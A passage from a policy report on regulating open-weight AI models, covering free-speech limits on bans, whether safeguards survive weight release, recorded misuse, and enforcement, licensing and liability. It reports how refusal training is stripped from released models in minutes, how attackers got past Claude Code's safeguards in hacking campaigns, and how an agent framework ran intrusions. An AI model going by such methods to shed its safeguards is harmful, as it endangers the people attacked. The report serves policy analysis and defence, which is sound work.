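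Prosecuting an individual who reposts banned weights is the least vulnerable of the three to a First Amendment challenge, because the punishment comes after publication and requires a conviction. *Corley* is a close precedent, because the defendant had posted a program that other people wrote. Someone who reposts weights to protest against the ban has a better claim to be expressing something. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply to such a protest, but expects the government to win if its interest is important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and the restriction goes no further than that interest requires.

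The defendant might do better to argue that the law is too vague. A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. New Jersey's law met this standard because, as Krause explained, it covers a narrow group of files defined by what they can do, regardless of the user's skill. A ban on weights that exceed a published training threshold could probably meet it too, provided the person reposting them could find out how the model was trained. The phrase "can easily be modified", from the summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would be harder to defend. If it became part of a criminal offence, a person could break the law by posting a model whose danger depended on what a more skilled stranger might later do with it.

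## Whether safeguards survive after weights are released

A release gate protects people only if a model that passes it stays about as safe after its weights are released. Most protections developers use today would not meet that condition. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start works better, although experiments published in 2026 suggest this protection can wear off faster than the first results implied.

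The filters that run around a hosted model do not come with its weights. A developer can publish filters alongside a model for honest businesses to use, but anyone who holds the weights can trivially turn the filters off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

Safeguards trained into a model stay in its weights after release. The usual one is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves in place most of what it learned in pretraining, the long first stage when it learns from a huge body of text. Someone who undoes the refusal training therefore has a model that retains most of that knowledge and may no longer decline to share it.

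### How easily refusals come off

Removing refusals from a published model is cheap, quick and common. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety company, tested models that people had altered with free software. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

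The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that users had downloaded these 13 million times. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, but the figures mean that most people who want an altered model need no skill, because somebody else has already made one. The creator also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

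The test is weaker evidence of how dangerous the altered models are. Reference books list lethal doses of well-known poisons, so that answer adds almost nothing to what people could already find out. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said the company does not release versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. These replies are reasonable if the companies judge a model by what it can do once its refusals are removed.

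Training models to resist tampering has not solved the problem. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five that researchers had trained specifically to resist it. For every model, at least one attack produced compliance with harmful requests while largely preserving general abilities. Most of these models were small, but the House committees' figure of about $4,400 for removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model suggests that size offers little protection. An official deciding whether a developer may publish a model should therefore not count its refusals of harmful requests as a safeguard.

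### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something dangerous, an attacker gains much less by removing its refusals. The best-known evidence that developers can achieve this comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering had little effect on how well the models did on general tests, but made them do much worse on questions about dangerous biology.

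The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models showed substantial resistance throughout the 10,000 training steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. Defences that developers add after pretraining do far worse. Casper and colleagues report that the best of these last only several hundred steps when independent testers attack them.

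Filtering also had limits in these experiments. A filtered model could still answer a question about dangerous biology if the user gave it a paper containing the answer, and a model with a search tool can find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the paper without the model, but a novice might need the model to explain it. Adding a second defence made the models worse at using such papers, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

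How thoroughly a developer filters training data seems to matter a lot. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* found that the model was still about as good at biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without these cuts. The remaining biology text may have been enough for the model to learn the subject.

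Two studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on how much better filtering of training data could help. Both used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the model did as well as an ordinary one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

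A common objection to filtering is that a model trained without dangerous material might be too "naive" to notice when someone is using it for harm, as Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times. Rathi and Radford found that models whose training data was filtered word by word learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Models whose data was filtered by document learned this badly and also refused many ordinary requests. The objection therefore has some force against document filtering, the cruder method, which *Deep Ignorance* used.

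The less encouraging study is *DETER*, by Glarou and Jaggi (2026) at EPFL, a Swiss university. They filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model of about one billion parameters. After training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of one book, the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 3,000 times as many tokens.

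The two results do not directly contradict each other. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well theirs predicted the next word, and a model may pick up the vocabulary of medical papers before it learns many facts. The EPFL model was also smaller, and the researchers tuned each attack to succeed as fast as possible, though a real attacker would do the same. Until someone repeats the 2025 experiment with attacks tuned this way, the figure of 300 million tokens is better read as the result of one test than as a guarantee.

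Glarou and Jaggi also tested a remedy. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. An attacker then needed about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the model lost little of its general ability. This advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model they tested. Still, 2.1 million tokens is about a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining text, and Kimi K3 has more than 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest model they tested.

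There is less evidence outside biology and medicine. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it, as Tencent had with its Hy4 model. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive hacking material from training is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". Hacking is harder to filter than virology because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it, which takes much the same knowledge in either case, so a model made worse at attack may also be less useful for defense.

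### Storing dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering gives a developer one model with one set of abilities. A company that wanted to sell a version with advanced virology to vaccine laboratories and publish another without it would have to pay for two training runs. The modular method from AE Studio and Anthropic, which Amodei mentioned in July, is meant to avoid this.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small group of extra weights to a model for each sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology papers, the virology group always learned from them, while the general weights learned from them only part of the time. Deleting the virology group afterwards removed most of what the papers had taught. The researchers made groups for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, so one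 training run could produce 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of groups kept or deleted. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data.

The researchers tried to train the deleted knowledge back in and failed, but they used only about half a million tokens on each subject, roughly a six-hundredth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover some of it. Roland and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models remained better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms. A very large model might therefore know a worrying amount of virology even without its virology module.

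The method's main advantage over filtering is that it works better when labels are imperfect, as they inevitably are in a training set of trillions of words. When the researchers removed half the labels, a filtered model predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The modular model did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60%, so it still had considerable ability on those subjects.

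Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The researchers have not tested how the method interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They measured how well their models predicted text and did not measure what people could do with them.

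### Testing a deliberately worsened version

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most detailed published example of a developer removing the safeguards from its own model before release to find out how much harm it could do. The researchers assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, data on dangerous subjects and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

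The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. Then they trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on all but one test, where it scored one point higher. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1. The hacking training achieved little, and without hints the model failed every exercise that involved breaking into a simulated network.

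According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI then published the weights. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions with the safeguards stripped out followed. These would undermine OpenAI's decision if it had relied on the model's refusals, but it had assumed that people would remove them.

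The test could still have underestimated what an attacker might achieve. OpenAI's hacking data contained no examples of previously unknown software flaws, and its researchers did not try adding the filtered biology documents back. They also did not give rival open models the same hostile training, so they could not say how dangerous those models would be at their worst. The test shows only what OpenAI could do in the summer of 2025, and people will keep improving their tools for years after the weights come out.

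Few developers have followed the example. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since run such tests on Inkling. DeepSeek's new policy calls only for testing models without the filters used on its hosted service.

### What researchers do not yet know

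Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which concern filtering training data. Models sometimes work out general facts from scattered pieces of information, so a model might gain a dangerous ability from documents that are each harmless. Filters that work on English text may fail on other languages, images and video. A developer may not discover a filtering mistake until the end of a long training run, when correcting it could mean starting again.

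Most researchers who test safeguards study fine-tuning, but people can also alter a model by merging it with another or compressing it, and a safeguard that withstands one change may fail against another. There is no agreed set of attacks that a model should have to withstand, and testing every possible attack is impractical. If a government writes a pass mark into law, a developer could therefore meet it with a safeguard that works only against the listed attacks.

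It is also unclear how much resistance to fine-tuning is enough. Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which is well within the reach of a determined person. That person might still be unable to get the right documents to train on, but researchers have not established how hard this is. Getting documents on common medical knowledge is trivial, but getting ones that describe the unpublished tricks that make a laboratory procedure work could be very hard.

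### Misuse on record

Synthetic images of child sexual abuse are some of the clearest evidence of harm from open weights. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making them. Openness contributes directly to this harm because offenders use versions that other people have altered for the purpose, and no provider sees the requests.

The evidence from hacking is harder to interpret. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) puts the number compromised at about 140, some with only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders did further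 work inside nine organisations.

The group used ARTEX, a program that lets a language model plan an intrusion and run the commands while a human operator directs it. It could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person typing. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) explains that the techniques were familiar. At one Greek government body, the attackers got in with keys from a 2022 file, and the organisation had probably never changed those keys. The model's main effect was to let one operator attack many more places at once.

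ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek, whose weights are public, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. But the attack may not have depended on open weights. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or used a hosted service, whose operator could have noticed the traffic and closed the account. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that, according to ARTEX's documentation, the framework can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The case is good evidence that DeepSeek's models are useful to spies, but weaker evidence that keeping their weights private would have stopped this group.

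Researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, told The Straits Times that Chinese hackers like DeepSeek for its low cost, its weak safeguards and the freedom to customise it (*China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*). Only the last clearly requires open weights, though publishing the weights also helps keep the price down. The most capable open model, Kimi K3, was apparently not the most misused. In August, TeamT5 had not recorded any incidents involving it, and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run.

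AI has not made every attacker effective. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes an AI agent that chose targets and tried to break in without further instructions. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks uncovered the operation when the agent accidentally exposed its own files. All of the agent's attempts failed, and the hacker carried out the three successful attacks by hand.

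CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reports that in November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. This supports the view that criminals use whatever models they can get, but it does not show how many attacks would have failed without open weights.

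### What closed models still offer

Supporters of open release can point to strong evidence that closed models fail too. Another CrowdStrike report, which kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* summarises, describes four hacking campaigns between May and August 2026 in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code and got past the model's safeguards. One attacker targeted at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina and stole patient records. Another, in Indonesia, had limited technical skill but broke into several government sites. A third reached Claude through a Chinese proxy service, which makes it harder for a provider to know its real customers.

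Fine-tuning services are also vulnerable. Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can disguise harmful training data to pass a provider's checks. A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore faces some of the same attacks as a developer that publishes weights.

The provider of a closed model can close accounts and correct the model after something goes wrong. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. An attacker who gets past a closed model's safeguards may therefore have to find another way next month, while someone who strips the safeguards from an open model has to do it only once, and the result will keep working for everyone who downloads it. TeamT5's researchers said that Western models take much more effort to bypass, which suggests that the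 difference matters to criminals in practice.

The value of monitoring users and closing accounts depends on the harm. A hacking campaign takes thousands of requests over days or weeks, so a provider that is watching has many chances to notice and stop it. A person looking for one missing step in making a pathogen might need only a few answers, and closing the account the next day would not take them back. For that kind of danger, a closed model's advantage is mostly the filters that block an answer before the user sees it. An open model has no equivalent protection unless the developer kept the knowledge out of the model before publishing the weights.

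## How far rules reach small firms and individuals who copy and modify weights

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that people can alter a downloaded model and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. A government that wants to restrict a model after release therefore has to deal with everyone who holds a copy. It can find large businesses fairly easily, but it has almost no way of finding a person with a laptop. How much that matters depends mostly on the model's size.

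### One model along the chain

Suppose testers find a serious danger in Kimi K3, and Congress makes it illegal to distribute or run the model in the United States. Its developer, Moonshot, is out of reach in China, so the government would have to work through the others who distribute or run the model.

| Control point | Who the government can identify | What could bind them | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
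| Model hub | The hub, and the accounts that uploaded copies | An order to remove the file and its modified versions | Copies people already have, foreign hubs, file-sharing networks |
| Host | Companies that advertise access to the model | An order to stop running it | Hosts abroad with no American business |
| Cloud provider | The provider, and whoever pays for the chips | A duty to question customers and cut off banned use | Customers who lie about what they run |
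| Application maker | The company that sells the product | Disclosure rules, consumer law, product liability | Makers that hide the base model or don't know what it is |
| Firm running it privately | The firm, if somebody inspects or reports it | Fines, audits, conditions in government contracts | Firms that nobody has a reason to inspect |
| Individual at home | Usually nobody | Criminal law, once the police have found the person | Nearly all private use |

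Hugging Face is an American company and could delete the K3 page within minutes. Modified copies are harder to find among the site's public models, which numbered more than two million by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). The site can find exact copies by comparing hashes, but compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the file and therefore the hash. It could compare the weights themselves, since light fine-tuning changes most of them only slightly. That would take much more computing, and an uploader could still prevent the comparison by encrypting the file.

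Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a developer uploads a model to somebody else's site, the developer is the model's provider, not the site. The EU's Digital Services Act requires sites to respond to notices about illegal content, but this duty covers a model only if the model itself is illegal.

Commercial hosts are the easiest parties to find because they have to advertise. A cloud provider that rents out bare machines knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has and for how long, but it doesn't normally look at what the customer runs, so it wouldn't know whether three busy servers held K3 or some other large model. A law could require cloud companies to ask customers what they run, and most businesses would answer truthfully. Requiring inspections would catch more people, but it would also take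 away the privacy that leads many customers to rent their own machines.

The model inside an application may be hard to identify, even when the application's maker is known. *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, from Homeland Security News Wire, reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, released in March as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the government, was a version of DeepSeek V3. People discovered this by reading the model's configuration files, which they could not have done with a product that only gives answers through an app. Some makers may not know which model their own product uses. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, in several countries, before anyone uses them.

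Some firms run a model on their own machines because their data cannot leave the premises. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the example of work with classified or legally privileged documents. No outsider would see such a firm using K3. But a law firm would probably stop using a banned model without any inspection, because it could lose its licence to practise and its employees might report it. Rules reach most established businesses through this kind of caution. An individual at home has much less to lose, and the only record of the download may be an IP address in the hub's logs.

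### How size changes what a rule can reach

A model's size determines how many of these parties its users need. The memory required to hold the weights is roughly

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter, but people often compress the weights to 4 bits, which makes a model slightly worse and much cheaper to run. At 4 bits, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, such as K3, needs 1.4 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so holding the weights takes 18 chips, and handling users' requests takes more. Servers usually contain eight chips, so the model needs three servers. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer machines are needed, but the hardware still costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop.

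| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | What can run it | Download time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop | 5 minutes |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | A powerful desktop or laptop | 47 minutes |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | A laptop with 128 GB of memory | 80 minutes |
| 405 billion | About 200 GB | A server or an unusually large workstation | 4.5 hours |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | Several servers, or one with the newest chips | 31 hours |

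Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes more than thirty laptops, due on sale in autumn 2026, that can run models of about 120 billion parameters without connecting to a server. A ban on a model that fits on such a laptop could remove it from download hubs and hosting services, but anyone who already had the file could still run it as before.

With K3, a ban on hosting would affect nearly everyone who uses the model, because few people own the servers it runs on. A private person could still keep the file, since a two-terabyte disk is cheap. An enthusiast could run the model from ordinary memory and disk, but would wait a long time for each answer. A criminal gang that wanted to run hundreds of copies at once would need to rent chips, steal access to them or find a host abroad, and somebody might notice any of these. The ban would also protect less over time, because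 the archived file stays the same while hardware gets cheaper.

Distillation weakens it faster. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 336 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's answers, including one with 8 billion parameters that needs about 4 gigabytes at the same precision. It is worse than R1 but learned some of R1's way of reasoning through problems. According to a Stanford report cited by Gomes, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, partly because small models learned to do what only large ones could do before.

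So a government that can control a dangerous ability while it exists only in very large models may have a year or two before the ability reaches hardware the government cannot monitor. That estimate is a guess, and the delay probably varies by subject. A small model can store fewer facts, so detailed knowledge of virology may stay limited to large models for longer than a general skill such as writing persuasive emails.

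### The EU's one-third rule for modifiers

Most people who modify a model are doing something harmless, such as teaching it the vocabulary of insurance claims. The EU therefore had to decide when a modifier should take on the duties of a model's provider. The European Commission's general test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when that happens, it compares amounts of computing. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if

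computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

Suppose a developer trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

One third of this is 2.1 × 10^24. A small firm then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of leases, which takes

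6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

The firm is 50,000 times below the threshold. To reach it, the firm would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, far more text than any small business has.

The difference in cost is just as large. In its worked examples, the European Commission assumes that an H100 chip performs 989 trillion operations a second at its peak and achieves half that in practice. At that rate, the fine-tuning takes 24 chip-hours, or eight chips for three hours. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the firm pays about $70. Reaching the threshold would take 1.2 million chip-hours and cost about $3.5 million.

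If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original developer used, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. In the example, the second figure would lower the threshold from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 operations, which the firm could cross by training on about 79 billion tokens. A company that plans to do a lot of further training therefore has a good reason to choose a base model whose developer discloses how it was trained.

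Even a modifier that meets the criterion has to document only its own changes and the new training data, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only that data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that come with such a model. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present, though it expects more to do so as companies spend more on further training.

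Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need almost no computing. If the 100,000 tokens that undid the data filtering in the *DETER* experiment were also enough for the 70-billion-parameter model, the attacker's computing would be 50 million times below the threshold. The Commission's counting method also helps developers who distill models, because they can leave out the computing used to train the larger model that supplied the answers.

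The criticism is correct about what the rule measures, but lowering the threshold would do little to fix the problem. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model to help with a crime will not file documentation, while thousands of honest firms would have to. It would be better to consider the kind of change made to the model. The guidelines allow this, since the test is whether the model has changed significantly and the one-third figure is only an indication. The Commission could say that a business which removes the safeguards from a model with systemic risk, and then offers the result to the public, has changed the risk significantly however little computing it used. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it gives crossing the one-third line as the case in which this happens. Neither the guidelines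 nor the FAQ is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Whether a ban could work through companies

MacCarthy would enforce a ban through hubs and cloud companies, while Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania expects governments to act earlier, before weights are released. In Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, Mollick predicts that if models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos are considered risky, China will not want them open either. Both approaches rely mainly on companies, because they are few and have a lot to lose.

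According to SiliconANGLE, adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence. Zhipu's listing has not had that effect, but some companies might stop using its models anyway for fear of misreading the law. A government that wanted a ban to be effective and fair would have to say plainly whether it covers downloading free model weights.

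Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* makes the difficulty concrete with some cases that a ban on Chinese models would have to cover:

- An American company runs a Chinese model on its own servers. A ban could cover this, but officials would seldom learn of it unless the company told them.
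- An American startup improves a Chinese model. The law would have to say how much change turns it into an American one. If any trace of the original counts, the startup loses its work. If a little fine-tuning is enough, anyone can escape the ban for $70.
- Somebody hosts a modified version in Europe. An American law could reach the host if it belonged to Amazon or Microsoft, but a purely European company could ignore it. Americans could still connect to the service unless the government also blocked foreign websites.

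None of these makes a ban impossible. Each makes it either leakier or more intrusive, and lawmakers would have to choose which.

Another objection is that people would keep using the models unobserved. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that people share published weights "globally in minutes" and that a ban would stop only legitimate American users. The download times in the table suggest that Peng is right about small models but exaggerates the speed for the largest. Gomes predicts that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, use will shift to informal channels, foreign clouds and providers outside Western regulation, all of which are harder to audit.

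Gomes offers two pieces of indirect evidence. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But breaking an office rule is much less serious than breaking a criminal law, and some of those organisations only suspected it. The second piece of evidence is that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips. This shows that people will evade restrictions on valuable goods, but not how many more chips would have reached the same buyers without the restrictions. Smuggling chips also requires transport and false papers, which copying a file does not.

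The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that restrictions would make foreign models opaque to American researchers while leaving them available to everyone else. A ban could avoid most of this cost by exempting security researchers and government testers. The exemption would also help people who test their clients' defences. Mishcon de Reya notes that closed models regularly refuse some of the tasks this work requires.

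The dispute depends a good deal on what the ban is supposed to prevent. Some harms grow with the number of people involved. If a model makes fraud easy, removing it from every hub and host would stop the less determined criminals, and society would gain even if a thousand others kept their copies. If the danger is that one person might make a pathogen, a ban that stops 99% of users could still fail completely. A ban enforced through companies therefore works best against the harms that ordinary criminal law handles best, and is least effective against those that lead people to propose a ban. The exception is a model too large to run without a company's help, because even determined users would need the company's servers.

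Gomes would prefer to put controls in the chips. New chips would have to keep a signed record of any training run above a set size and check in periodically with an authority, or lose some of their abilities. The controls would reach even people whom the authorities cannot find. But Gomes acknowledges that older chips would keep working for years without them. A log of large training runs would also miss the small jobs where controls are most needed, such as the $70 fine-tuning job in the example above. Recording jobs that small would mean monitoring almost everything people do with powerful chips.

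### Other files that governments have tried to suppress

Governments have tried for decades to stop people from copying files, with mixed results. MacCarthy compares banned weights with pirated works and child abuse images, and the Atlantic Council compares them with encryption. Neither comparison fits exactly, but each helps with part of the problem.

Piracy is the closest technical comparison. In 2001 American courts were able to shut down Napster, a music-sharing service, because it ran a central index of its users' songs. File-sharers moved to networks that had no central index and that courts could not shut down. The LLaMA weights spread through one of these, BitTorrent, in 2023. Pirated films are still easy to find, but most people pay for a streaming service because it is simpler and safer. A ban on weights might have a similar effect if there were a legal model about as good and nearly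 as cheap. Without one, more people would have a reason to look for the banned file.

Child abuse images face much stricter enforcement. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, large websites scan uploads against lists of known images, and police forces work together across borders, yet the images still circulate. This campaign has advantages that a ban on a general-purpose model would lack. Investigators can recognise the material on sight, there is no legitimate trade in it, and hardly anyone defends it. A file of weights looks like any other list of numbers, and K3 has thousands of law-abiding users who would oppose a ban. Scanning also works better for pictures, because a resized picture still looks much the same to the software, while a fine-tuned model can differ from the original in the one respect that matters.

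The British government's 2025 bill on AI tools that generate child abuse images is a more useful precedent. It made possessing, creating or distributing a tool designed for this purpose a crime, with up to five years in prison. The offence covers models that offenders have altered to make such images, but not the general image models they started from. Police who seize a computer can charge its owner for having the tool, without having to prove what the owner did with it. Legislators could treat some altered language models the same way, such as one trained to design pathogens. Some models altered for harm already exist. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have found open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. The offence would not cover the thousands of models that people have altered merely to stop them refusing, unless the law forbade that too. Forbidding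 it would create a far broader crime, since many people want an unrestricted model to write fiction, test security or simply avoid irritating refusals.

For about a decade, the American government had mixed success in limiting the spread of strong encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. But the export rules did affect companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave Americans strong 128-bit encryption and most foreigners a 40-bit version, which a researcher in France broke in eight days in 1995. The rules thus kept strong encryption from millions of ordinary users abroad, who were not the people the government feared, while anyone determined to have it could get it. The government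 gave up most of the controls in 2000. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the deliberately weakened encryption, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

The Atlantic Council concludes from such episodes that the law should regulate "conduct, not code". The encryption case supports that conclusion for technologies that protect far more people than they endanger. It is weaker evidence for a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, because email encryption could not have killed thousands of people directly. The case does suggest asking whether the people who would comply with a proposed ban on weights are the ones whose compliance matters.

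### Licences, takedowns and liability

A developer can try to use its licence to control people who modify the model. Some licences forbid particular uses, such as harassment or unlicensed medical advice, and require anyone who passes on the model to pass on the same restrictions. The European Commission accepts safety terms in an open-source licence if they are proportionate and don't single out particular groups of users. It also lets developers verify users' identities before a download, provided they don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. A developer could therefore keep a list of everyone who took the weights directly from it without losing the EU exemption, but the list would not include people who got a copy from somebody else.

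Licences are hard to enforce because only the developer can sue, and it has to find the breach first. Moonshot can see which companies advertise K3, so its demand for a contract with large hosts may work, but it can't see what a private firm runs on its own servers. The legal basis is also uncertain. American copyright law protects works by human authors, and a training program sets the weights, so a court might decide that nobody owns a copyright in them. The licence would then bind people only as a contract, and someone who received the file from a third party could argue that they had never agreed to it. A government also can't rely on a licence to protect the public, since a developer may ignore breaches that don't cost it money.

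The same uncertainty affects takedowns. Under American copyright law, a website avoids liability for what its users upload if it removes material after the owner complains. In March 2023 Meta used such a complaint to make GitHub take down a program that downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights, but the weights kept circulating. If copyright doesn't protect weights, developers lose this quick remedy, and a government would need a new law to replace it.

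Models removed from a site can reappear, even on the same site. In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, from Hugging Face. Other users uploaded copies there again, as the licence allowed. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies, and users moved many of them to Hugging Face. In both cases the copies were still legal to share. A hub under a court order would try harder to keep copies off. Because so much software downloads models from Hugging Face automatically, their removal from that site would inconvenience many people who never look for files elsewhere.

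Liability applies after a model has harmed someone. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, and an injured person must prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. A business that substantially modifies a product can become liable as if it had made it. Unlike the one-third rule, this does not depend on how much computing the business used. The firm that fine-tuned a model on leases would face little risk, because the directive mainly compensates people for injury and for damage to their property or data. A firm that sold a chatbot for people with depression, after training away the original model's caution about suicide, could face serious claims.

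The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it would not normally cover a hobbyist who uploads an altered model. Gomes accepts that liability gives businesses an incentive to be careful but does little about misuse by people who are not selling anything. Liability may also deter small firms less. A company worth $200,000 cannot pay for $50 million of damage, so its owners may take bigger risks than a large company would. Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary products, but insurers could hardly cover the damage from a pandemic.

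### What compliance would cost a small firm

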